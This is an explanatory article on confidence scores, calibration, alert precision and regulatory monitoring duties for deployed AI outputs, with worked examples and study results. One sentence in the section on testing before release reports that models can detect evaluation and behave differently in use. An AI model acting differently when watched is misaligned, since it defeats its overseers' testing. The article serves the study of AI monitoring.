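# Confidence limits and automatic alerts for AI outputs: how they are set and how they fail

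## What is monitored, what an alert is, and who requires it

Confidence limits and automatic alerts are controls on AI systems already in use. An organisation attaches a number to what a system produces, decides in advance which values are acceptable, and sets a response to those that are not. The response may be a message to an engineer, a review by a member of staff, or an automatic step such as withholding an answer. Organisations rely on these controls because their systems often produce far more outputs than anyone could read.

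The monitored number for a single output is usually a confidence score, which is meant to estimate how likely that output is to be correct. For a large group of outputs, it is a statistic, such as the share of a day's answers with low scores or the rate at which users complain.

### Why ordinary software monitoring misses wrong answers

Companies that run online services already monitor whether a server is reachable, how long it takes to respond and how many requests end in an error code. These measures catch failures that slow or stop the service, but not errors in the content of a language model's output. If a model invents a refund rule, the server still returns well-formed text within a second or two, along with a success code, and the dashboards show no problem.

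*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes operational monitoring from functionality monitoring. Operational monitoring measures the infrastructure and whether it delivers a consistent level of service. Functionality monitoring measures whether the system still works as intended. The report's other four categories are human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Limits and alerts on AI outputs belong mostly to functionality monitoring, and a system can stop working as intended while its operational figures are perfect.

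Testing before release only partly shows how an AI system will behave in use. Programmers test a conventional program by comparing its result with the one they expect. But generative systems can give different outputs for the same input, as Rao and colleagues point out, so a good test result guarantees less. Users also bring questions and situations that the testers never tried. In some cases, researchers have found that models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

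### A limit on one output and a band on many

Suppose a company's support assistant, a language model, answers 2,000 customer questions a day. Software attaches a confidence score to each answer. If the score is below a limit the company has set, the answer goes to a human agent instead of the customer. On a normal day, this happens to 4% of the answers, or 80.

The software applies the limit to each answer separately, at the moment of release. If an answer fails the limit, the company escalates that answer alone, which means passing it to a person or a stronger system.

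A band is a rule about a statistic of many answers, here the number per day that score below the limit. The company picks a period it regards as normal, called the baseline, and works out how much the daily count varies around 80 by chance. It then sets the band so that ordinary days fall inside, as a factory does with a control chart. If 160 answers score below the limit one Tuesday, the limit works as intended and an agent sees each one, but only the daily count shows that there are twice as many as usual. A product launch may have brought unfamiliar questions, or the search tool that supplies the assistant with documents may have broken.

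The company also has reason to watch for low counts. If only 20 answers score below the limit, customers may be asking easier questions, or the scoring software may have started giving nearly every answer a high score. In the second case, the limit no longer protects customers from bad answers.

Neither control can replace the other. One disastrous answer moves the daily share by a twentieth of a percentage point, too little to take it outside any sensible band. Some problems get past both controls. If the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the document that the assistant reads, the assistant keeps quoting 30 days, with high scores, because the document supports that answer. The count stays near 80 and no alert fires. Both controls are only as reliable as the scores they use, and in particular the scores' calibration, which is how closely stated confidence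 matches observed accuracy.

### What an alert is and how it can be wrong

An alert is the signal that monitoring software sends when a score crosses its limit or a statistic leaves its band. Alerting can fail in two basic ways. A false alarm is an alert sent when nothing that matters has changed or gone wrong. A missed problem is one that triggers no alert.

A band also has a detection delay, which is the time, or the number of outputs, between a change and the first alert after it. If the support assistant starts to fail on a Monday morning and the company computes its count at midnight, the delay is at least most of a day, and the assistant may have sent 1,500 answers by then. A narrower band shortens the delay for small changes but causes more false alarms, so every method for setting a band has to balance the two.

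Teams can define a false alarm differently. For example, a product launch might change the mix of questions and push a monitored count outside its limits. If the assistant handles the new questions as well as the old ones, some teams would record a false alarm, while others would record a correct detection because the inputs did drift. False-alarm rates from two organisations are therefore hard to compare unless both state what they counted.

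Alert precision is the share of alerts that point to a real problem; in medicine the same quantity goes by the name of positive predictive value. It depends on three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that pass without one. The base rate is the share of all cases that contain a problem. Then:

alert precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

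The first term in the denominator counts the correct alerts and the second counts the false ones. Take a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which sounds good, and a base rate of 1%:

alert precision = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%

If 20 of 2,000 outputs are wrong, and the detector catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the 1,980 correct outputs, staff receive 18 real alerts and 99 false ones. Most of the 117 alerts are false, even though the detector is right about most outputs, because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1. Hospital alerts for sepsis have the same problem.

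Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters most.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Base rate | Alert precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 95% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 95% | 1% | 15.4% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% | 66.7% |
| 100% | 95% | 1% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 99% | 1% | 47.6% |

Perfect sensitivity barely improves precision, while raising specificity from 95% to 99% triples it by removing four fifths of the false alarms. The base rate has the largest effect, but it changes over time and is the only one of the three that the alert's designer does not control. During a real incident, when perhaps 10% of outputs are bad, two alerts in three are correct. In quiet months, which is when staff form their opinion of the detector, most of its alerts are false.

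By the formula, alert precision cannot exceed the base rate divided by the share of outputs that the detector flags. The support assistant's limit flags 4% of answers. If 1% of its answers are wrong, precision would be at most 25% even if the limit caught every wrong answer, and agents would read at least 60 good answers a day to find 20 bad ones. That may be acceptable where a wrong answer has serious consequences.

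The same formula applies to a band if we count days instead of answers. The base rate is then the share of days on which something has really changed, which may be well below 1% for a stable system.

### Where the methods come from

These statistical methods are much older than AI. In 1924 Walter Shewhart, a physicist at the American telephone manufacturer Western Electric, proposed a chart for factory measurements with limits on either side of the average. Inspectors were to treat variation within the limits as ordinary and look for a cause only when a point fell outside them. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a test that adds up small deviations over time, so it can detect a slow shift that no single point would reveal. Lenders later adopted stability indices, which compare the distribution of recent applicants' credit scores with the distribution when the lender built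 its model.

Software engineers came to monitoring through DevOps, the practice of building automated testing and monitoring into the whole process of writing and releasing software. Rao and colleagues write that the field was converging on DevOps by 2008, and that machine-learning operations, or MLOps, extended the idea to trained models. They judge that these tools provide only a small part of the monitoring that more advanced AI systems require.

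### Who asks for monitoring

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Its item Measure 2.4 calls on them to monitor a system's functionality and behaviour in production. *Measure*, the chapter of NIST's accompanying playbook that covers this item, suggests watching for anomalies with tools such as control limits (the edges of a band) and confidence intervals. It also suggests verifying that alerts are in place for when new inputs or predictions are distributed differently from those in testing, comparing outputs with the correct answers as these become available, and warning users when outputs may be unreliable.

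For the item on validity and reliability, NIST also lists steps that might follow an alert, such as asking a person to review the system's action, telling downstream users that the system is operating outside its validated range, and logging what happened. The playbook has no figures for any of this, and the organisation has to answer documentation questions such as how much drift from baseline performance is acceptable. NIST is now revising the framework and plans to update the playbook afterwards.

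The European Union has gone further and written monitoring into law, though mainly for systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk. Four articles matter here:

- Under *Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition, such systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics in the instructions for use.
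- Under *Article 26* in the same edition, deployers, the organisations that use the system, must monitor its operation on the basis of those instructions. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.
- Under the Commission's text of *Article 72*, providers must collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use, following a written plan.
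- Article 73 obliges providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, as a rule within 15 days of learning of them.

Under the first two articles, the provider declares an accuracy level in the instructions, and the deployer monitors on the basis of those instructions. The declared level is therefore the natural reference point for the deployer's alerts, although the law does not prescribe how to use it.

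None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 15 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is, or is part of, a product covered by existing EU safety law.

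It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73 apply. The amending law postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but these two articles are in Chapter IX, so Digital Policy Alert's regulation database entry *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* dates both from 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives December 2027 and August 2028 for incident reporting as well. The later dates are more convincing, because the postponed sections contain both the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and the requirements that Article 72 monitoring is supposed to check against. Until those sections apply, the two articles have little to apply to. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* is consistent with this reading, since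 its list of rules enforceable since August 2026 includes those on prohibited practices, transparency and general-purpose models but not the high-risk rules.

Many systems will come under the rules later or not at all. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline. According to Latvijas Banka's summary, the uses in Annex III include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. A shop's AI assistant that answers questions about deliveries would not normally be covered, so its owner would set limits and bands for commercial reasons.

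The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7) of April 2011 was for years the standard reference in American banking, and NIST cites it in the playbook. The Federal Reserve asked banks to keep monitoring a model after adopting it and to compare its predictions with actual outcomes. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance that encouraged makers of AI-enabled medical devices to plan how they would monitor performance after release.

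None of these texts sets a minimum confidence score, a maximum error rate or the width of a band. The figures in the EU rules concern procedure, such as six months for logs and 15 days for incident reports. A single number would be hard to defend because an error in a diagnosis can do far more harm than one in a film recommendation. Each organisation therefore chooses its own limits, and regulators have no official value to compare them with.

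### How settled the methods are

In AI 800-4, published in March 2026, NIST tried to find out what practitioners know about monitoring and where they are stuck. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. At the same time, Rao and colleagues reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and following citations and participants' suggestions until they had 87. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop remarks by theme.

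Rao and colleagues' central conclusion is that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still "nascent". One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others did not know what the plan was once a tool had found an anomaly. Some said that each use case computed its metrics differently, which kept their organisation from building shared monitoring tools. Another said that measuring uncertainty was extremely important but ignored in practice. When the aim was to check that a system still works as intended, people worried less about what to measure than about how to measure it well. The difficulties recorded in the study included detecting drift and scaling human review, since reviewers may be unable to keep up as a system gains users.

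The workshops provide evidence about opinion and practice. They did not test any monitoring method, so they are a weaker guide to whether particular methods work, and the number of remarks on a theme does not show how common the problem is. But the people who run these systems are well placed to know whether agreed standards exist, and their complaints about the lack of standards match the absence of figures in the official texts.

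It may also make the field look younger than it is. Rao and colleagues cite Kemell and colleagues' suggestion that relevant research exists under other names, and the factory and credit-scoring methods are obvious candidates. Statisticians worked out decades ago how often charts like Shewhart's and Page's give false alarms. The standard results assume that successive measurements are independent and that the measuring instrument, which for a language model is often the confidence score, is reliable.

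## Confidence scores: where they come from and how accurate they are

A confidence score is an estimate that software can obtain in several ways. It can read the probabilities that a language model computes while generating text, prompt the model to output a number, compare several answers to the same question, or use another model to evaluate the answer. These methods differ in cost, required access, and accuracy. In most measurements from 2026, the scores were too high.

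### Where the scores come from

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each token, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. When the output is a one-word verdict, software can use the probability of that word as the confidence score. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* for models that mark students' answers. From the 20 most probable tokens, they separately added up the probabilities of all spellings of "yes" and of "no", then used the total for the model's verdict as the score.

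A model computes token probabilities as it generates an answer, so they need no further call to the model. However, most commercial providers do not release them, and Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) could therefore obtain them for only two of the nine models studied in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*. In longer answers, a model may also divide its probability between different wordings, such as "We close at six" and "Closing time is 6 p.m.", so that each sentence looks unlikely although both give the same hour.

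Any model can be prompted to state its confidence along with its answer, for instance on a scale from 0 to 100, and this takes only one call. But the number is generated text, and ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench* that it may partly reflect how the prompt was phrased. The number can also be misinterpreted. If a model answers "no" with a confidence of 0.95, the probability of "yes" is 0.05, and Sun and colleagues argue that confusing the two has made stated confidence look less reliable than it is. A cruder method judges confidence by the answer's wording, for example by counting hedging phrases such as "probably".

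Agreement among repeated samples requires more computation. The software asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and takes the share of answers that agree with the majority. With five samples the cost is roughly five times as high. This works for verdicts and short answers, but two long answers rarely match word for word. Semantic entropy, which Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues credit to Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, deals with that by first grouping the answers that have the same meaning. In its simplest form, if a share p of the samples falls into each group, then

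semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Suppose the support assistant answers a refund question ten times. Seven answers give 30 days, two give 14 and one gives 60. The entropy is about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed, so a high value means low confidence. Grouping the answers usually takes another model, which adds computation. Agreement also doesn't rule out a shared error. If the assistant's source document contains the old refund period, all ten answers will repeat it.

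An organisation with answers already marked right or wrong can train a separate predictor of correctness. The predictor may use the token probabilities, features of the question, or the model's hidden states, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes text. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested such predictors, which they call correctness probes. A trained probe takes little computation to run, but training it requires marked answers, and hidden states are available only to those who run the model themselves. Sun and colleagues avoid hidden states by asking the model ten yes-or-no sub-questions about each case and combining the replies by logistic regression. Their method uses ten calls per case and at least 155 labelled examples.

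Finally, a judge model can read the question and the answer, and perhaps the source documents, and rate the result. This requires at least one more call, often to a larger model. It suits long answers that no simple rule can check. The judge also makes mistakes, so its ratings need calibrating like any other score, and they may shift when the provider updates the model.

### Calibration and discrimination

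A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value t from 0 to 1,

P(answer is correct | score = t) = t

Few answers have exactly the same score, so analysts sort them into bins of similar scores and compare each bin's mean score with its accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean score in bin|

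In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had, by its own estimate, at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model gave a probability for each, then worked on them for almost three weeks. The researchers dropped 13 problems that were already solved or badly stated. The model resolved nine of the other 87, with proofs that a computer checked.

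| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Share resolved | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 0.230 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 0.124 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 0.107 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.041 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of about 0.51. Since every bin is too high, this is almost exactly the difference between the mean stated probability (0.617) and the share resolved (0.103). If some bins were too high and others too low, the overall averages could match while the ECE stayed large. But errors in opposite directions within one bin do cancel, so the ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bin edges.

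The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a score of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum, and a correct one adds 0.01. A forecaster gets the lowest expected Brier score by stating the true probability. The model's Brier score on the conjectures was 0.351. Stating 0.5 every time would have given 0.25, and stating 0.10 every time about 0.09.

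A mathematician could still have used the model's probabilities to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many problems would be resolved. Discrimination, the ability to rank correct outputs above wrong ones, is usually measured by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Here the AUC was 0.714. The model resolved four (24%) of the 17 problems with a stated probability of at least 0.75, compared with 7% of the rest.

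Part of the overconfidence comes from the study's design. The model chose the problems using its own estimates of the chance of success, which favours problems where those estimates were too high. It also made these forecasts before doing any work, whereas most confidence scores describe a finished answer.

A score can also be well calibrated without discriminating between correct and incorrect answers. If 80% of a system's answers are correct and every answer has a score of 0.8, the ECE is zero but the AUC is 0.5. No limit on this score would help, because it would stop either every answer or none. Operators need discrimination to catch errors and calibration to know what error rate a given limit implies.

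### Which sources give better scores

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared three of the sources on the same task. Seven open-weight models, from 4 to 120 billion parameters, decided whether students' science answers met an item in a marking scheme, using about 22,750 responses from three datasets. Stated confidence was the best calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement among five samples and 0.235 for token probabilities. The extra calls needed for sampling therefore gave no improvement over stated confidence. All five samples agreed in 89.5% of cases, although the models were right only about three times in four.

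Among the larger models, token probabilities had the worst calibration (ECE) on all three datasets but the best discrimination (AUC) on two of them. A team that plans to recalibrate its scores anyway might reasonably prefer token probabilities.

The best calibrated model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.100 and an AUC of 0.668. The authors consider that discrimination strong. A correct verdict scored higher than a wrong one about two times in three, so many errors still had high scores. Nearly all of the model's scores lay between 0.7 and 0.9, and fewer than 1% were below 0.6, so a limit of 0.5 would stop almost no verdicts. On one dataset, keeping the error rate among automatically accepted verdicts to 5% would have meant accepting only 11.5% of all verdicts.

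Clustering also restricts which limits an operator can choose. Sun and colleagues studied nine models on three yes-or-no benchmarks, which gave 25 usable combinations of model and dataset. Stated confidence gave between 1 and 13 distinct cut-offs, with a median of six, and the most common value typically covered 58% of cases. An operator has to accept or escalate all answers with the same score together, so one who wanted to automate 70% of cases might have to choose between 35% and 93%.

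The coarse scores nevertheless ranked cases well, averaging 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure measures how well the scores separated "yes" cases from "no" cases, which is not quite the same as separating right answers from wrong ones. Combining ten sub-questions raised the median number of cut-offs from 6 to 228, but it improved the ranking in only 4 of the 25 combinations. Sun and colleagues also asked for scores to three decimal places, and the ranking got worse in all six tests.

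The style of an answer was a much weaker guide. In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) studied a system that answers questions from retrieved documents and must decide when to try again with a more resource-intensive search through a graph of linked facts. One signal for that decision was based on the wording of the first answer, including how often it hedged. Its AUC for predicting when the graph search would do better was 0.483, slightly below chance, and its correlation with the need for that search was −0.006. Lathkar's explanation is that such signals measure how an answer is written rather than what information it lacks.

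GPT-4o's explicit rating of its own confidence was more informative than its wording. On 160 questions that required three linked facts, with one of the facts supplied, the rating had an AUC of 0.684, against 0.564 for the wording. But higher ratings went with a greater need for the expensive search, so a limit that escalated questions with low ratings would have escalated the wrong ones. Lathkar got better results from a predictor trained on 200 labelled questions, which could learn that high confidence is a warning sign on questions with several steps. Its AUC was 0.759 on one group of two-step questions and 0.669 on three-step ones. The paper describes this predictor once as boosted decision trees and once as a logistic regression, so these results deserve less weight than the others.

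### Frontier models in late 2026

Models were poorly calibrated on very hard questions at the start of 2025. When Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) appeared, every model tested had a calibration error above 80% and an accuracy below 10%. By August 2025, the errors on its leaderboard ranged from 34% to 89%. These figures exaggerate the problem because the organisers included only questions that several leading models had failed. Later tests use more ordinary material, and most still show overconfidence.

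Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six frontier models 41 questions, three times each, about a synthetic set of finance and insurance documents. In one condition the models had only the documents that contained the answer; in the other, those documents were mixed with irrelevant files. In the first condition, GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90 and was right 83% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely and was close to calibrated. The grading program rejected some correct answers because of their format, so the true gaps between confidence and accuracy are probably smaller. With irrelevant files present, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional regrading reduced that share to about half.

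*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) covers eight models on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images. All eight were overconfident, by as much as 59.6 points. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested how well models judge whether a text contains invented claims. It compared two GPT-6 models with decision models, which are built specifically to choose between options.

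| Model | Task | Mean confidence minus accuracy, in points | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Resolving open conjectures | +51 | Khaitan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Document questions, answers scored 90 or more | +16 to +17 | Sánchez |
| Claude Fable 5 | Document questions, answers scored 90 or more | 0 to +5 | Sánchez |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | MMMU-Pro | +10 | *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* |
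| gpt-6-luna | Judging hallucinations | +18 | *Decision Models as Judges* |
| gpt-6-sol | Judging hallucinations | +16 | *Decision Models as Judges* |
| Specialised decision models | Judging hallucinations | +4 to +12 | *Decision Models as Judges* |

The tasks differ too much to rank the models from the table, but the results show that operators need to check a frontier model's score on their own task before treating it as a probability. The judges' discrimination was also moderate, with average AUCs from 0.67 to 0.73.

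On some tasks, confidence is hardly related to correctness. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models had to identify a teenager's answer. The correlation between confidence and correctness was +0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose confidence was slightly higher when it was wrong. Gemini's mean confidence was 88 out of 100 and Fable's was 68, so whether an answer passed a limit of 80 would have depended mainly on which model the operator used.

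The most favourable results come from ffrench-Constant and colleagues, who put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. They treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on accuracy and discrimination, so these results do not show how much of each model's advantage came from calibration.

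### Repairing a miscalibrated score

An operator with some marked answers can recalibrate a score without touching the model. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which has a single adjustable number, T:

1. Set aside answers that people have marked right or wrong and that played no part in training.
2. Convert each score p to a logit, z = ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. Find the T that makes the observed outcomes most probable when z / T replaces z. In practice, software minimises the negative log-likelihood.
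4. For each new answer, divide the logit by T and convert it back: new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75, and a score of 0.50 stays at 0.50. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5 and a T below 1 pushes them away, but no T moves a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. Temperature scaling could not have corrected the conjecture forecasts, which were all at least 0.5 when the true rate was about 0.1.

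Platt scaling adds a shift by replacing z with a × z + b, and fits a and b to the marked answers. For example, with a = 1 and b = −2.5, 0.60 becomes 0.11 and 0.85 becomes 0.32, which are much closer to the conjecture results. The curve still has a fixed S shape, so it will not fit scores whose errors follow another pattern.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy should not fall as the score rises. The procedure sorts the answers by score, merges neighbouring groups where the higher-scoring group has lower accuracy, gives them their joint accuracy, and repeats until accuracy no longer falls. In Sánchez's results for Claude Fable 5 with only the relevant documents, the one answer with a score below 60 was correct, as were 4 of 5 between 60 and 79, 13 of 20 between 80 and 89, and 92 of 97 at 90 or above. Accuracy falls across the first three groups, so the procedure merges them into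 one with 18 correct answers out of 26. Everything below 90 then gets a score of 0.69, and everything else gets 0.95. The result fits the data but leaves only one useful cut-off. The lower group also contains only 26 answers, and isotonic regression readily fits chance variation in small samples.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports GPT-4.1's token probabilities for 554 decisions about where to place an object. The mean probability was 0.973, but only 53% of the decisions were correct. Temperature scaling with T = 16.5 lowered the mean to 0.531 and the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157. The AUC went from 0.644 to 0.623, a difference well within chance. (Temperature scaling can change the ranking of answers only when there are more than two options.) After scaling, the Brier score was 0.271, worse than the 0.249 that would have resulted from giving every decision the same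 score of 0.53.

### What recalibration cannot add

All three methods use only the old score, so two answers that both score 0.9 will get the same new score, however else they differ. Dey and colleagues illustrate this with a system that gives every answer a score of 0.8. The system gets 80% of its answers right, and the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. Its calibration is perfect, but anyone who looked at the questions could predict each failure.

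They also express the point as an equation. For any way of remapping a score,

mean squared error = outcome noise + information hidden by the score + mapping error

Outcome noise is the uncertainty that would remain even with all the available information about the question and answer. Hidden information is the variation in accuracy among answers with the same score. Mapping error is the squared gap between the remapped score and the true accuracy at that score, and it is the only term recalibration can reduce. Suppose the minutes-and-hours system had originally scored every answer 0.9. Its mean squared error would be 0.17, and correcting the scores to 0.8 would lower it to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is all hidden information, so a predictor that could recognise the time questions would bring the error to zero.

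Gains in practice are smaller. Dey and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, comparing a rich predictor with the best version of it that used only the original score. On yes-or-no reading questions, the rich predictor's mean squared error was 0.012 to 0.017 lower for all four models. On multiple-choice science questions, it was clearly lower for only one model.

Recalibration may still make limits easier to set. When Sun and colleagues read token probabilities from GPT-4o-mini, most of the scores were above 0.99, too close together for a system that sets limits in steps of 0.005. After temperature scaling spread the scores out, the share of cases that such a system could automate at a 5% error rate rose from 0–5% to 63–75%. Scaling would not have increased that share for an operator who could set the limit to any number of decimal places.

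### How training and new inputs disturb calibration

Language models first learn to predict text, and developers then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage, and the later stages damage this calibration even when they improve accuracy. One cause is the conversational format, because models that have learned to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Another is that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points more on average than admitting uncertainty.

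Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers has a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this kind of training raised the mean confidence of the open model Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98. It also narrowed the spread of the model's scores, which leaves less room to set a limit. Supervised training on worked examples can reverse the damage. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), it restored calibration in a smaller Qwen model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

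Developers can also reward calibration directly, but this can fail. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state a confidence before and after reasoning, and if both kinds of training start together, the first estimate collapses to a handful of values and never recovers. By contrast, the decision model in *GLiDE* (2026) had a mean confidence of 82.6%, close to its accuracy of 81.5%, with no later correction. For models that reason at length, the score's usefulness also depends on when software reads it. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, confidence became informative only once the model had settled on a line of reasoning. After distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one, confidence was useful early but could later be misleading.

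A model update can therefore make an old limit meaningless. A change in the mix of questions can also do this, even if the model stays the same. Suppose answers with a score of 0.8 are correct 90% of the time on routine questions and 60% of the time on difficult ones. If two thirds of these answers are to routine questions, their overall accuracy is 80% and the score looks calibrated. If a product launch reverses the proportions, accuracy at the same score falls to 70%.

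*GLiDE*'s model had a good average ECE, but its ECE was 1.8% on language tasks and 7.5% on knowledge tasks. Among the hallucination judges, calibration depended more on the dataset than on the model. On one dataset, gpt-6-luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95. Lathkar gave the model some or all of the three facts a question required. With one fact, the link between high confidence and the need for escalation grew stronger (the AUC rose from 0.613 to 0.656), and it faded only when the model had all three.

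Recalibrating on the new questions requires marked answers, which may not exist yet. Dey and colleagues instead train a correctness probe on old marked answers, use it to predict whether the new answers are correct, and fit an isotonic map to those predictions. Across six changes of difficulty, task or subject, this reduced the mean squared error by 5 to 16% compared with an isotonic map fitted to the old data. It was less reliable on harder mathematics problems, where it did better than the old map for a Llama model but slightly worse for a Qwen model.

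Improving a score's calibration can also sharply change how many answers pass a limit. In one of the mathematics tests, the system accepted answers with a score of at least 0.90 and sent the rest for review. Adapting the Qwen model's scores to the new problems lowered the highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers accepted automatically fell from 73% to zero.

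## Choosing the confidence limit for a single output

An operator who knows what errors and reviews cost can calculate the limit. If the number of reviewers is fixed, the operator has to choose a limit that sends them no more outputs than they can review. An operator who has promised a maximum error rate needs a statistical test to find a limit that meets it. These approaches can give very different limits for the same scores.

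### Weighing errors against reviews

Suppose a score p is the true probability that an output is correct. A wrong output costs the operator E once released, and a correct one costs nothing. A review costs R and always puts errors right. Releasing the output then costs (1 − p) × E on average, and reviewing it costs R. Release is no more expensive than review when (1 − p) × E ≤ R, which rearranges to

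release if p ≥ 1 − R / E

If a review costs 2 dollars and an error costs 40, the limit is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. One in 20 outputs with that score is wrong, so releasing one costs 2 dollars on average, the same as reviewing it. The average cost of release is 40 cents at a score of 0.99 and 8 dollars at 0.80. Reviewers also miss errors, which makes a review worth less. If they catch only 80%, the limit falls to 1 − 2/(0.8 × 40), or about 0.94.

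*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) proves that if the score is calibrated, no other rule based on the score alone has a lower expected cost. Without calibration, the rule can be expensive. Suppose outputs with a score of 0.95 are right only 85% of the time. Releasing one costs 0.15 × 40 = 6 dollars on average, and reviewing it costs 2. The operator believes that release and review cost the same, but loses an average of 4 dollars on each output released, or 400 dollars a day if there are 100 such outputs daily. Scores that are too low also waste money. If outputs with a score of 0.90 are right 99% of the time, the operator pays 2 dollars for each review to avoid an expected loss of 40 cents.

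In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove a general version of this. Adding a constant bias to every score has the same effect as moving the limit by that amount in the opposite direction, and the expected cost rises with the size of the bias.

Brom and Weigang measured the effect on 1,000 Portuguese requests to a digital assistant, using decision models that pick the user's intention from five options. They counted each error as equal to ten reviews, which gives a limit of 0.90. With Jev, a well-calibrated model available only through its vendor's interface, errors and reviews together averaged the equivalent of 0.25 reviews per request. Tuning the limit on labelled data would have lowered that only to 0.23. With Laya, an open model, the average was 0.99 using its original scores, almost the same as reviewing every request, and 0.79 after temperature scaling. When each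 error counted as 100 reviews, Laya's average was 3.04 before scaling and 1.28 after it, so reviewing every request would have been better in both cases.

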